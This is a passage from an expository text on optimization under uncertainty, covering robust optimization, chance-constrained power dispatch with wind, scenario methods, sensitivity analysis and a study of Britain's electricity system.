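|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal plan) | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Budget, Γ = 1 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 948 | 12.5% |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 1 | 50.3 | 43.1 | 929 | 4.3% |
| Intervals | 90.9 | 0 | 909 | 0% |

The interval plan is a scaled-down version of the nominal plan. It reserves 10% for every item of either product, so mixing the products gains nothing, and the solver still chooses the corner solution, which makes only one product. The budget and ellipsoid plans include both products because they assume that the errors won't all reach their worst values at once, and such errors do less damage to a mixed plan.

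That advantage depends on the errors being independent. If one worn machine slows both products by the same percentage, the chance of exceeding capacity rises from 12.5% to 25% for the budget plan and from 4.3% to about 15% for the ellipsoid plan, while the interval plan remains safe.

The probability bounds are nearly useless with only two coefficients. The budget plan's true chance of failure is 12.5%, but the bound is 78%. The bounds become useful when a constraint has many terms. If the workshop makes 100 equally profitable products under the same 10% uncertainty, the interval plan gives up 9.1% of output. A budget of Γ = 30 or an ellipsoid with Ω = 3 gives up 2.9% and limits the chance of failure to 1.1%.

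Constraint 372 doesn't benefit in this way. It has seven uncertain terms in the optimal plan, and one of them makes up half of the negative total, so errors have little chance to average out. An ellipsoid with Ω = 3 would require a margin of 182 at that plan, even though a margin of 104.9 already covers every error the intervals allow. In such cases, Ben-Tal and colleagues use only the part of the ellipsoid that lies inside the intervals. In the NETLIB models, the interval and ellipsoid plans were fairly close.

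### The price of robustness

For every NETLIB model in the study, protection against 0.1% errors worsened the objective by less than 1%. The PILOT4 constraint could fall short by 450%, but that percentage is large only because the requirement is small. The missing 104.9 is 0.1% of x₈₈₀. Where the other constraints leave room for an adjustment of that size, a robust plan need not differ much from the nominal one.

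The robust plan can also differ completely from the nominal plan and still be only slightly less profitable on paper. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example of a company that extracts the active agent for a drug from either of two raw materials. The agent costs $10,000 a gram from the first material and $9,995 from the second, so under the nominal plan the company buys only the second, for a predicted profit of $8,820. But the agent content of the second material varies by 2%, and that of the first by only 0.5%. If the second material is 2% weak, the company makes 2% less of the drug and its profit drops by 21%, to $6,929. Under the robust plan, the company buys only the first material and is guaranteed $8,295, about 6% less than the nominal prediction. If the content is equally likely to be at either end of its range, the nominal plan earns less than $7,900 on average, which is below the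 robust plan's guaranteed profit.

Robustness worsens the objective more in an antenna design from the 2002 article by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. The antenna has 40 rings, and the design sets the weights for combining their signals. The aim is to minimize the strongest reception from unwanted directions, on a scale where reception from the wanted directions is close to 1. The nominal design reaches 0.018. The robust designs reach 0.065 with an ellipsoid and 0.110 with intervals, which is 3.6 and 6 times worse. But with random errors of up to 0.1% in the weights, the nominal design's figure was between 97 and 536 in 100 trials, while the robust designs stayed at 0.066 and 0.110. The price of robustness is measured against the nominal objective value, which no real antenna could have delivered in this case.

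### What the method takes as known

Ben-Tal and colleagues list three assumptions behind robust optimization. All decisions must be final before the true data are known. The decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the data lie inside the uncertainty set. The constraints are hard, meaning that even a small violation is unacceptable for data inside the set. A plan that is safe for errors of up to 15% may therefore fail badly at 15.1% without violating the method's guarantee, which covers only data inside the set.

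The first assumption matters for PILOT4. If x₈₈₀ is a decision, such as an order placed in advance, then the plan can fall short by 104.9. But x₈₈₀ has a coefficient of exactly 1, so it may instead be a running total that the modeler introduced for convenience. Such a total would adjust once the true coefficients became known, and treating it as fixed in advance would exaggerate the possible shortfall. Ben-Tal and colleagues advise modelers to eliminate such variables before building the robust counterpart.

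The same caution applies to equations. With exact data, "supply equals demand" and "supply is at least demand" often lead to the same plan. With uncertain demand, no fixed supply can equal every possible demand, so the equation's robust counterpart has no solution, while the inequality's may be easy to satisfy. The same problem arises when a modeler rewrites an inequality as an equation by adding a variable for the unused amount, as textbooks routinely do. Two formulations that are equivalent for exact data can have different robust counterparts, so robust optimization adds a new way to make a modeling mistake.

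Robust optimization depends on dividing the model into *structure*, which includes the list of variables and constraints, and *data*, the numbers in them. The data may be uncertain, but the modeler must know the structure. A missing constraint is an error in the structure, so an uncertainty set of any size can't correct it.

Dantzig's bouillon diet is a simple test of robust optimization. Suppose the model's only constraint is a limit of 1,500 calories and each cube has 7.5 calories, so the nominal plan is 200 cubes. If the calorie figure may be 10% too low, the robust plan is 182 cubes. This plan is safe against every error in the data table, but it still has no limit on salt. Dantzig would have had to add a salt limit to the model before he could treat it as uncertain, and even a rough limit would have ruled out the 200 cubes.

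Robust optimization might have missed the vinegar error, even though the error was in the data. The table listed vinegar's water content as zero, and a 10% margin on zero is still zero. The NETLIB study's rule also treats numbers as simple as 0 or 1 as exact. To cover the correct figure, the range would have had to run from 0 to 95% water, and an analyst who suspected an error that large could look the figure up instead.

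A robust plan may satisfy a forgotten constraint by luck. If the shops take only 60 of the workshop's first product, the budget plan meets that limit because it calls for 47.6 of each product. The interval plan exceeds it, calling for 90.9, even though it is the most cautious of the four.

### Which robust counterparts a solver can handle

The derivation depends on finding the worst errors for a given plan. In a linear constraint, the effect of the errors is a linear function of them, and maximizing a linear function over a convex set is easy. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that a solver can efficiently handle the robust counterpart of a linear program (that is, the counterpart is tractable) for essentially every convex uncertainty set that is itself tractable. A nonconvex set is also acceptable in principle, because a plan that withstands two combinations of errors also withstands every weighted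 average of them, so the analyst can add those averages to make the set convex.

For curved constraints, the damage from an error can grow faster than the error. The worst case is then usually at a corner of the set, and a box of 50 intervals has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time. The results in the 2002 article and the book come to this:

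| Constraint | Uncertainty set | Robust counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Intervals, budget or other polyhedron | Linear program |
| Linear | Ellipsoid | Conic quadratic program |
| Convex quadratic | One ellipsoid | Semidefinite program, a larger convex type |
| Convex quadratic | Intervals | NP-hard in general |
| Semidefinite | Ellipsoid | NP-hard in general |
| Any of these | Short list of scenarios | Same type, with one copy of the constraint per scenario |

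When the exact robust counterpart is too hard to compute, a conservative approximation may be enough. For convex quadratic constraints with interval uncertainty, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an approximation that accepts only safe plans. It can reject a safe plan, but only one that would fail if the errors were π/2 (about 1.57) times as large. Analysts rarely know the size of their errors that precisely, so the loss is tolerable.

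Robust optimization can also handle whole-number decisions. If the uncertainty set is polyhedral, the robust counterpart of a linear model with integer variables is also a linear model with the same integer variables. But such models are often hard to solve even with exact data, and so are their robust counterparts.

When no reformulation exists, Gorissen and colleagues recommend an iterative method instead. The solver first finds a plan for the nominal data. A second search then looks for the data errors that harm this plan most, the analyst adds them to the model as a scenario, and the solver runs again. The process ends when the second search finds no errors that break the plan, often after a few rounds. It resembles Dantzig's repeated repairs to his diet model, except that a program looks for the next failure.

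The effect of nonconvexity depends on where it occurs. If the set of robust plans is nonconvex, a local solver may return a mediocre plan, but the plan is still safe. If the search for the worst errors is nonconvex, the duality method still gives a safe plan wherever the dual can be computed, because the dual gives an upper bound on the damage. That bound may be far too high, making the plan more cautious than it needs to be. The scenario loop lacks this protection, because a local search can stop at moderately bad errors and miss the worst ones. The analyst then believes the plan is robust when it is robust only against the errors the search found. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2006), in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, write that, in general, a computable counterpart requires at least a convex problem whose constraints are linear in the plan and linear in the data.

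### Does planning for the worst case distort the plan?

Brown and Rosenthal tell analysts to plan for many possible futures, but they warn that searching for a worst-case plan "will distort your results" when no plan can handle every scenario. They suggest looking instead for a plan that meets the requirements of as many scenarios as possible. In their military work they still look for the worst case, but only among a reasonable set of outcomes.

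The distortion can be severe. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski construct a small model with two uncertain coefficients that always add up to 2, each between ½ and 1½. Two activities must add up to 1:

a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

One of the plans (1, 0) and (0, 1) is feasible whatever the coefficients are, but the robust counterpart has no solution. It treats each constraint separately, so a single fixed plan must satisfy the first constraint when a₁ = ½ and the second when a₂ = ½, even though a₁ and a₂ can't both be ½ at once.

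A budget doesn't help here, because it limits errors within one constraint and the conflict is between two constraints. The remedy is to stop assuming that every decision is fixed in advance. A firm that restocks monthly can base its June order on May sales. Optimizing over all rules for such decisions is usually intractable, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski restrict the rules to linear ones. For example, an order might be a fixed amount plus a fraction of last month's sales, with the solver choosing the fraction. In the few applications they knew of, mostly in inventory management, this made the plans much less conservative.

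Budgeted and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets address the more common complaint that all the coefficients in a constraint are unlikely to take their worst values at once. In the example with 100 products, they reduced the loss of output from 9.1% to 2.9%. This reduction depends on the errors being independent, and an analyst who isn't sure they are has to choose a larger Γ and lose some of the reduction.

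The *globalized robust counterpart* relaxes the other two assumptions. The plan must be feasible for a normal range of data, and outside that range any violation may be at most a stated multiple α of the data's distance from the range. Suppose the workshop makes one product, and an item normally uses at most 1.02 units of capacity but could use 1.10. Protecting against only the normal range allows 98 items, which would need 7.8 units more than the workshop has if each used 1.10. Protecting against the full range allows 90.9. With α = 95, the workshop makes 95 items and is 4.5 units short if each uses 1.10. Brown and Rosenthal's alternative doesn't limit violations this way, since a plan that satisfies 19 scenarios out of 20 may fail the last one by any amount.

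Worst-case planning can also sacrifice profit unnecessarily. Several plans may share the best guaranteed profit, and the solver may return one that earns less than the others under ordinary conditions. Gorissen and colleagues describe a simple remedy. The analyst solves once more to maximize profit under the nominal data, while holding the guaranteed profit fixed.

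## Power dispatch with uncertain wind: chance constraints

Robust optimization plans for the worst data in a set, as if an opponent had picked them. The analysts who scheduled heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey in the 1950s started with a model of this kind and abandoned it. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) describes their approach. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) explains that the "clairvoyant malevolence" of such an opponent was a poor description of the weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather would create more demand than it could supply. This had already happened several times, and each time it took extraordinary measures from outside the company to relieve the crisis. A model that requires the company to meet demand in all weather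 therefore has no feasible plan. The analysts instead wrote the policy as a *chance constraint*, which must hold with at least a stated probability.

Operators of power grids with wind farms face a similar problem every few minutes. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012) applied chance constraints to this problem and tested the result on grids with up to about 3,000 nodes.

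### How ordinary dispatch overloads lines

Every fifteen minutes to an hour, a grid operator sets the output of each controllable generator by solving a problem called *optimal power flow*. The solver looks for the cheapest outputs for which supply equals demand, every generator stays within its range, and the flow on every line stays within its limit. The model uses a single forecast for wind power.

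Between dispatch runs, the wind departs from the forecast, and the generators automatically make up the difference, each covering a preset share. Supply still equals demand, but power now flows differently through the network, and some lines may exceed their limits. An overloaded line heats up and sags. If it stays hot long enough, it trips (drops out of service), and several trips can start a cascade of failures.

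Where cheap power has to cross a line, the solver fills the line exactly to its limit, so about half of all deviations push the flow over it. Bienstock and colleagues found such lines in simulations of ordinary dispatch:

| Grid | Wind as a share of demand | Lines that exceed their limits |
|---|---|---|
| Test grid with 118 nodes | 5% | Five lines, at least 8% of the time |
| Poland, 2,746 nodes, demand raised by 10% | 2% | Six lines over 45% of the time, one over 10% |
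| Poland, 2,746 nodes | 20% | Two lines half the time, one a third of the time |
| Bonneville, US Northwest, 2,209 nodes | 9% | Eight lines, from about 4% to about 50% of the time |

The operator could prevent overloads by subtracting a safety margin from every line limit, but this would also restrict lines that the wind barely affects and make dispatch cost more than it needs to.

### Deriving the Gaussian form

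Let ωₖ be the amount by which wind farm k departs from its forecast, and σₖ the standard deviation of ωₖ. Generator i produces a base amount p̄ᵢ and covers a share αᵢ of the total deviation, so its output is p̄ᵢ − αᵢΣωₖ. The shares add up to 1. Under the usual linear approximation of power flow, the flow on a line is

f = f̄ + Σcₖωₖ,

where f̄ is the expected flow and cₖ is the extra flow from one more unit of wind at farm k, after the generators have adjusted. If the deviations are independent, the standard deviation of the flow is s = √(Σcₖ²σₖ²). If they are also Gaussian (normally distributed), so is the flow, because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian. For a line limit F, the chance of an overload is then at most ε exactly when

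f̄ + z·s ≤ F,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 1%, z is 2.33.

Suppose a line has an expected flow of 90, a standard deviation of 8 and a limit of 100. The limit is 10/8 = 1.25 standard deviations above the expected flow, so the chance of an overload is 10.6%. With a target of 1%, the expected flow can be at most 100 − 2.33 × 8, or about 81.4.

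The solver can also leave the expected flow unchanged and reduce the standard deviation. Suppose the variation comes from one wind farm with a standard deviation of 10, and the line carries its power to a city. A gas plant next to the farm covers 20% of each deviation and a plant in the city covers 80%, so 80% of each deviation travels along the line. If the plant next to the farm covers 60% instead, the standard deviation on the line falls to 4 and the allowed expected flow rises to 90.7, which makes the flow of 90 acceptable. Ordinary dispatch can't find this solution because it takes the shares as given. In the chance-constrained version, the solver chooses them together with the base outputs. The shares are linear decision rules of the kind Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend for inventory.

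The margin z·s has the same form as the ellipsoid margin in robust optimization, with z in place of Ω. The coefficients cₖ are linear in the shares, so s is a convex function of the shares. Since z is positive for any ε below 50%, the problem is a convex conic program.

### What the safer plan costs

On the Polish grid with 20% wind, the chance-constrained plan cut the largest overload probability by a factor of 200 compared with ordinary dispatch and raised the cost by less than 1%. Solving the problem for a grid of that size took about ten seconds.

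Commercial solvers had failed on the large cases. One ran for nearly an hour on a Polish grid without finding a feasible plan. Bienstock and colleagues wrote a method that first solves the problem without the margins, finds the margin that the plan violates most, adds a linear inequality for it and solves again. The added inequalities never exclude a plan that meets the real requirement. Four large cases took 2 to 25 rounds and at most about 30 seconds. In one Polish case, the cost rose from 7.0933 million to 7.0965 million over the rounds, an increase of less than 0.05%.

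The generators whose output changed most were often not near the overloaded lines. An operator who tried to repair the ordinary plan by hand, adjusting the plants next to each overloaded line, would probably not have found the solution.

One cost comparison is much less convincing, because the model counts wind as free and the cheaper plan had six times as much of it. On a 39-node grid, the chance-constrained plan handled 30% wind at a cost of 264,000. Ordinary dispatch, even with a 10% safety margin in its line limits, had to cut wind to 5% before the overloads became acceptable, and it cost 1,275,020.

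### When the wind doesn't follow the model

The study tested its plans for the Bonneville grid, which assumed Gaussian wind errors, against other distributions. The plans were meant to keep each line's chance of overload to at most 2.27%, a margin of two standard deviations. The worst line exceeded its limit 4.6% of the time under a strongly skewed Weibull distribution and 3.0% under a Laplace distribution. The study reports 1.3% for a logistic distribution, which looks too low because a single logistic error lies more than two standard deviations above its mean 2.6% of the time.

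Errors in the forecast itself raised the risk of overload more. If the mean wind was wrong by 25% at all farms, the worst line's chance of overload rose to as much as 15%. A 25% error in the standard deviations raised it to less than 6%.

The independence assumption may be the weakest. Bienstock and colleagues justify it by distance. At a wind speed of 10 meters a second, a gust travels about 9 kilometers in fifteen minutes, so farms more than 10 kilometers apart should fluctuate independently. But a weather forecast can be wrong for a whole region at once. If 18 equal farms affect a line equally and their forecast errors have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the flow is 2.1 times what independence implies, and a line meant to exceed its limit 1% of the time exceeds it 13% of the time. Ramseyer, Jacobs and Paolone (2026), in *Power Reserve Procurement Considering Dependent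 Random Variables with PCE*, write chance constraints for a joint distribution that includes such dependence.

The constraints also apply to each line separately. If ten lines each have a 1% chance of an overload, the chance that at least one is overloaded can be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Charnes and colleagues distinguish such individual constraints from a joint chance constraint, which here would limit the probability that any line is overloaded. A joint constraint is closer to what an operator wants, but it has no comparably simple formula, even for Gaussian errors.

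### Why most chance constraints are not convex

When the uncertainty isn't Gaussian, a chance constraint can leave gaps in the feasible set. Suppose a plant can normally produce 0 to 150 megawatts. In one kind of weather, which has a 4% probability, the grid needs at least 100 megawatts from the plant. In another, which also has a 4% probability, a line can carry at most 60 megawatts. The chance constraint allows the plan to fail with a probability of up to 5%.

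An output of 110 fails only in the second kind of weather and an output of 50 only in the first, so both are acceptable. An output of 80, halfway between them, is unacceptable because it fails in both, with a probability of 8%. The constraint allows each plan to fail in a few scenarios, and these can differ between plans. A local solver that starts near 110 may therefore never reach 50, which is cheaper.

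Ben-Tal and colleagues add that even checking whether a given plan satisfies a chance constraint is often difficult, especially when the permitted probability of violation is very small.

### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint at 1% requires the flow to stay within the limit in all but the worst 1% of cases. An analyst can instead require the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average flow in that worst 1%, to stay within the limit. Any plan that meets this requirement also meets the chance constraint, because the average is at least as large as the smallest flow among those cases.

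For a general ε, the conditional value at risk of a flow f is

minimum over t of t + (1/ε) × E[max(f − t, 0)],

where E is the average over the random data. If f is linear in the plan, max(f − t, 0) is convex, and averages of convex functions are convex, so a solver can handle the constraint. With a list of scenarios, it becomes a linear program with one extra variable for each scenario.

In the example with a standard deviation of 8, the multiple rises from 2.33 to 2.67 and the allowed expected flow falls from 81.4 to 78.7. Making the constraint convex can tighten it much more than this. For the plant in the previous example, no output meets the requirement at the 5% level, because even the best compromise, 80 megawatts, misses by 20 megawatts in both kinds of bad weather.

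The measure accounts for the size of an overload, while a chance constraint treats an excess of 1 megawatt the same as an excess of 100. Bienstock and colleagues prefer the chance constraint because a line trips after being hot for too long, so the fraction of time above the limit is a reasonable proxy. But they note that the line heats faster when the overload is larger.

### The scenario method

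In the *scenario method*, the analyst collects N records of the uncertain data, such as past wind errors, and requires the plan to satisfy the constraints in every one. The method doesn't need a formula for the distribution, but the records must be independent draws from the distribution that will produce the future data.

Passing all N records proves little by itself, since the solver chose the plan to pass them. A bound on the true failure probability has to correct for this selection. For a convex problem with d variables, the probability that the plan's true chance of failure exceeds ε is at most

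β = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i records out of N. For ε = 1% and β = one in a million, a problem with one variable needs 1,375 records and a problem with ten needs about 3,260. The Bonneville grid has 176 controllable generators, each with a base output and a share, which leaves about 350 free variables. It would need some 45,000 records. At one per quarter of an hour, that is about fifteen months of data, and neighboring quarter-hours are hardly independent.

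A record is a *support constraint* if deleting it changes the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints, much as d constraints are enough to fix a corner of a linear program. This limit is why the bound depends on d. The records that are not support constraints did not determine the plan, so they act almost like a test on fresh data.

A nonconvex problem has no such limit. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, show an example in which deleting any one of six constraints allows a better solution. Their remedy is to solve the problem first and then look for a small group of k records that gives the same solution as all N, for instance by deleting one record at a time and solving again. The guarantee then depends on k.

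The proof is short. Suppose a particular group of k records determines the plan, and the plan's true chance of failure exceeds some level ε(k). The other N − k records are independent of that group, so the probability that the plan passes them all is at most (1 − ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵏ. There are C(N, k) possible groups of that size. The total probability of a false guarantee is therefore at most

Σ C(N, k)(1 − ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to N − 1,

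and the analyst sets the levels ε(k) so that this sum equals β. With 1,000 records and β = one in a million, a plan that depends on 6 of them has a guaranteed failure rate of at most 5.4%, and one that depends on 11 has a guarantee of 7.7%. For comparison, the convex bound gives about 2.5% for a problem with six variables, and it gives it before anyone solves the problem.

In the nonconvex theory, nobody can choose N in advance to reach a given ε, and the guarantee is worthless if k turns out to be close to N. But a guarantee based on the observed k can still be far better than one based on a limit worked out beforehand. Campi and colleagues tested a control problem with eight whole-number inputs and 1,000 records. The earlier theory allowed up to 511 support records, too many for a useful guarantee. The actual number was 3, which guaranteed a failure rate of at most 3.9%, and in 100 repetitions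 the number of support records was always between 3 and 7.

The theorem covers any fixed procedure whose answer satisfies all the records, including a local search that may not find the best plan. Without convexity, it can still certify that the plan is safe, but not that it is optimal. Garatti and Campi later extended a sharper version of this counting argument, previously available mainly for convex problems, to nonconvex ones. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) also recovers guarantees in advance for nonconvex problems in which the uncertainty is an added term that doesn't depend on the decision.

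### Distributionally robust versions

If the analyst knows the distribution only roughly, the chance constraint can be required to hold for every distribution in a family. This is *distributionally robust* optimization, and the size of the family determines how cautious the plan is. For the line with a limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 8, the results are:

| Requirement at the 1% level | Highest allowed expected flow |
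|---|---|
| Chance constraint, Gaussian errors | 81.4 |
| Conditional value at risk, Gaussian errors | 78.7 |
| Chance constraint, Gaussian errors, mean up to 2 higher, standard deviation up to 10 | 74.7 |
| Chance constraint, any distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation | 20.4 |

The last row uses a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which replaces the multiple 2.33 with √((1 − ε)/ε), or 9.95. The larger multiple protects against distributions that put all their bad cases just beyond the limit, but it would leave most of the line's capacity unused.

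Bienstock and colleagues take the approach in the third row, keeping the Gaussian shape but letting the means and variances vary within a budget or ellipsoidal set. The problem stays convex, but the usual derivation by duality produces a very large, nonconvex formulation, so they add the most harmful variances one at a time as the algorithm runs.

Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that if the family contains every distribution on an uncertainty set, the requirement becomes the robust counterpart from the previous section. An analyst who starts with a chance constraint therefore moves toward worst-case planning as they become less sure of the distribution.

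### When a probability is known and meaningful

Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that most problems meet the conditions for a chance constraint. One condition is that the data are random. Each coefficient in PILOT4 has one true value, which nobody knows exactly, and a distribution of true values around the listed ones "most probably just does not make sense." A Bayesian would answer that a distribution can describe what the analyst believes, as in Smith and Winkler's correction. The constraint's guarantee then depends on how accurate that belief is.

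Even when the data are random, their distribution can be hard to identify, because learning the joint distribution of many variables without assuming a simple form takes an unrealistic number of observations. Grid operators face this difficulty when they decide how much reserve capacity to hold, a decision that often amounts to a chance constraint on the gap between supply and demand. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania began to size some of their reserves with simulated imbalances in January 2026, according to *Significant milestone for the Baltic Grid* (2026), a notice from the supplier, N-SIDE. *Dynamic reserve* (2026) describes how the US operator MISO sets its requirements from machine-learned forecasts of uncertainty. When Colpani (2026) applied eight methods from practice and research to identical inputs for one power system, the recommended secondary and tertiary reserves ranged from about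 424 megawatts to more than 1,700.

Ben-Tal and colleagues also ask whether a probability means anything to the person who bears the risk. Long-run frequencies are relevant to someone who plays a lottery every week, because they take part in hundreds of draws. The same person retires once, and a 95% guarantee on a pension fund is little comfort if it fails. Dispatch is more like the lottery, since a year has about 35,000 quarter-hours and an operator can check whether a line exceeds its limit in roughly 1% of them. But a blackout that starts when a line exceeds its limit is more like the pension fund failing, and the 1% target doesn't account for the blackout's size.

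All of these methods also assume that the distribution of errors doesn't depend on the solver's plan. This is sound for wind, because generator settings don't change the weather. The solver can change how strongly a wind error affects a line, which the formula for s accounts for, but not how likely the error is. The assumption weakens if the operator often shuts down wind farms to relieve full lines, which the power-flow study rules out, or if customers respond to prices that depend on the plan.

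The scenario method also assumes that the plan does not influence the errors. It can test a new plan on unused records of past wind because the same kind of wind will occur under that plan. If the plan does influence the errors, as it can when the model contains a learned function, records collected under earlier plans no longer provide a fresh test, however many there are.

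## Britain's electricity system: sensitivity analysis and near-optimal plans

Robust and chance-constrained models need a description of the uncertain data before the solver runs. In sensitivity analysis, the analyst solves the model with the best available figures, then works out how the answer would change if some of them were different. Textbooks teach it alongside linear programming because the solver already calculates most of the numbers needed.

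### Shadow prices, ranges and reduced costs

Suppose a firm makes two products, and a sales limit applies to the first:

maximize 3x + 2y
subject to x + y ≤ 100, x ≤ 60, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

The first product earns more, so the firm maximizes profit by making 60 of it and 40 of the second, for a profit of 260. One more unit of total capacity would let the firm make one more of the second product, so the shadow price of capacity is 2. Raising the sales limit by one would let it make one more of the first product in place of one of the second, so the shadow price of that limit is 1.

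A calculation called *ranging* finds the limits within which these prices hold. The price of capacity is 2 as long as capacity is at least 60. Below 60, the firm makes none of the second product and makes one fewer item of the first for each lost unit of capacity, so the price is 3. If capacity falls to 50, the predicted profit at a price of 2 is 160, but the best possible profit is 150. In a linear program, such a prediction can be too high but never too low, because the old prices still give an upper bound on the profit (2 × 50 + 1 × 60 = 160).

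Ranging also applies to the objective. The plan stays optimal while the first product's profit is at least 2, or while the second's is between 0 and 3.

The *reduced cost* of a product is its profit minus the value, at shadow prices, of the resources it uses. Suppose a third product earns 1.5 and uses one unit of capacity, which has a shadow price of 2. Its reduced cost is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so each item the firm makes lowers total profit by 0.5. This figure also holds only within a range, here the first 40 items. After that, there is none of the second product left to displace, and each further item lowers total profit by 1.5.

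All these numbers apply to one change at a time around one optimum. If the first product's profit falls to 2.4 and the second's rises to 2.5, each change is well inside its range, but together they make the second product the better one, and the best plan switches to making 100 of it. Under the textbook rule for simultaneous changes, the analyst expresses each change as a share of the largest change its range allows, and the plan is sure to stay optimal if the shares add up to at most 100%. Here the shares are 60% and 50%, which add up to 110%, so the rule does not guarantee that the plan stays optimal.

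### A dispute over its usefulness

Brown and Rosenthal call classical sensitivity analysis "bunk". They argue that shadow prices and ranges are of little use for judging how a plan will respond when all the inputs change, and that few real models are linear with continuous variables. They recommend *parametric analysis*, in which the analyst changes one or more inputs and solves the whole model again, as many times as necessary. This used to be impractical because a single run could take all night. They estimated in 2008 that better software alone had made solvers at least 10,000 times faster in fifteen years.

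Ben-Tal and colleagues object for another reason. They see sensitivity analysis as "aimed at a completely different question" from robust optimization. It describes how the optimal plan changes when the data change, as if the firm could learn the new data and plan again. A robust plan has to work even if the data turn out to be different after the firm has committed to it.

The PILOT4 model shows how different the answers to these questions can be. Its robust plan withstands every data error of up to 0.1%, and its objective is less than 1% worse than the original plan's. The best achievable objective therefore can't worsen by more than 1% under any of those errors. An analyst who kept solving PILOT4 with slightly different data would see no sign of trouble in the objective, although the original plan could miss one of its requirements by 450%.

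Parametric analysis has the same weakness, unless the analyst also tests the old plan against the new data. In *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) planned the energy supply of an industrial site in Germany from 2025 to 2045 under seven scenarios for the prices of electricity, gas, hydrogen and carbon permits. They found the cheapest plan for each scenario and calculated what it would cost in the other six. The plan for the scenario with the lowest gas price would cost 30.9% more than necessary in the scenario with the highest. Even the best of the seven plans would cost 6.1% more than necessary in its worst scenario.

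They then solved for a single plan that minimizes the largest such excess, called regret, and reduced it to 2.2%. This plan connects to both the gas and hydrogen grids and includes boilers that burn gas until hydrogen arrives. None of the other seven plans can switch fuels in this way, because each was the best plan for prices known in advance, so solving the model seven times did not show that keeping both connections was worthwhile.

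Shadow prices and ranges are more useful for finding faults in a model than for predicting the effects of changes. Brown and Rosenthal advise analysts to write out the dual problem and explain it in words, and they warn that a model with a nonsensical dual isn't ready for use. Dantzig's diet model would have failed this test. If its 1,500-calorie limit allowed 500 gallons of vinegar, the limit's shadow price was more than a kilogram of solid food per calorie, but a calorie of bran provides less than half a gram. When a model has a million variables and a few hundred constraints, its shadow prices are also much quicker to read than its plan.

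Ranging can reveal a fragile plan with almost no extra computation. In the two-product workshop, it would have shown the accountant that the plan depends on knowing the first product's profit to within 1%. But the shadow price of capacity in the workshop is 10, which looks normal, so it doesn't reveal that the accountant forgot the packaging.

### The least-cost plan and what Britain built

Governments use least-cost models to plan electricity systems decades ahead. When the real system departs from such a plan, the forecasts may have been wrong, or the country may have wanted something other than low cost. To separate these explanations, Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, modeled the UK electricity system from 1990 to 2014 with the benefit of hindsight.

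Her model, D-EXPANSE, finds the plants and output that meet demand at the lowest total cost, in five steps of five years. She entered the electricity demand that actually occurred and, as far as records allowed, the actual costs of fuel and construction. For operation and maintenance she had to use figures from studies in the 2000s. She then used the same figures to calculate the cost of what the UK really built. To test the effect of remaining errors in the data, she repeated the comparison 500 times with randomly varied costs, demand and technology data. The discount rate in the results is the annual rate at which later costs count for less:

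| Discount rate | Extra cost of the real system, 1990–2004 | Extra cost, 1990–2014 | Range in the 500 runs, 1990–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 5% | 16% | 13–23% |
| 8% | 5% | 12% | 9–17% |

Some extra cost over the full period was inevitable, because the optimum can't cost more than the real system if the real system is a feasible plan in the model. The size of the gap and the reasons for it are more informative than its existence.

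The largest difference was in gas. In the early 1990s companies rushed to build efficient gas-fired plants, while the least-cost plan has fewer of these and more new coal and nuclear plants. One reason was that the regulator wanted new companies to compete in the newly privatized market, which coal dominated. It let regional electricity companies pass the cost of power from the new gas plants on to their customers, despite evidence that these plants could be more expensive than the ones they replaced. Competition was therefore an objective alongside cost, but the model had no term for it.

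Coal and nuclear power also faced obstacles that the model left out. Uncertain public support and the nuclear industry's debts delayed new reactors. Pollution rules limited new coal plants, and more than half of the deep coal mines had closed by 1992. After 2005, climate policy led Britain to build wind farms and other renewable sources. The least-cost plan doesn't include them because the model had no climate policy.

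Hindsight accounts for another part of the gap. The solver's inputs included gas prices for the whole period. Prices rose after 2000, which made gas plants less attractive in the early 1990s than they seemed to investors at the time. The inputs also included the fall in demand after the 2008 financial crisis, so the plan adds no capacity in the last step, when the UK was still building. Trutnevyte concludes from the 500 runs that errors in the inputs don't explain the gap. But every run had perfect foresight, so we can't tell from them how much of the 9–23% comes from goals outside the model and how much from knowledge that nobody had. She suggests repeating the study with a model without foresight.

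### Searching for different plans at nearly the same cost

If many different plans cost almost the same, a planner can choose among them based on concerns that the model omits. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argued that analysts should use optimization to generate such alternatives. Adding a second objective, such as low emissions, and tracing the best trade-offs doesn't solve the problem of omitted concerns, because a plan that is worse than another on both objectives may still be best once a third concern is considered. Trutnevyte cites a study of vehicle fleets in which plans within 0.5% of the best trade-offs between cost and emissions varied more than the best trade-offs themselves.

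Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, applied the idea to land-use planning. Their method, which now has many variants, works as follows:

1. Solve the model and note the lowest cost, C.
2. Add a constraint that the cost may be at most (1 + ε)C, where ε is a tolerance such as 5%.
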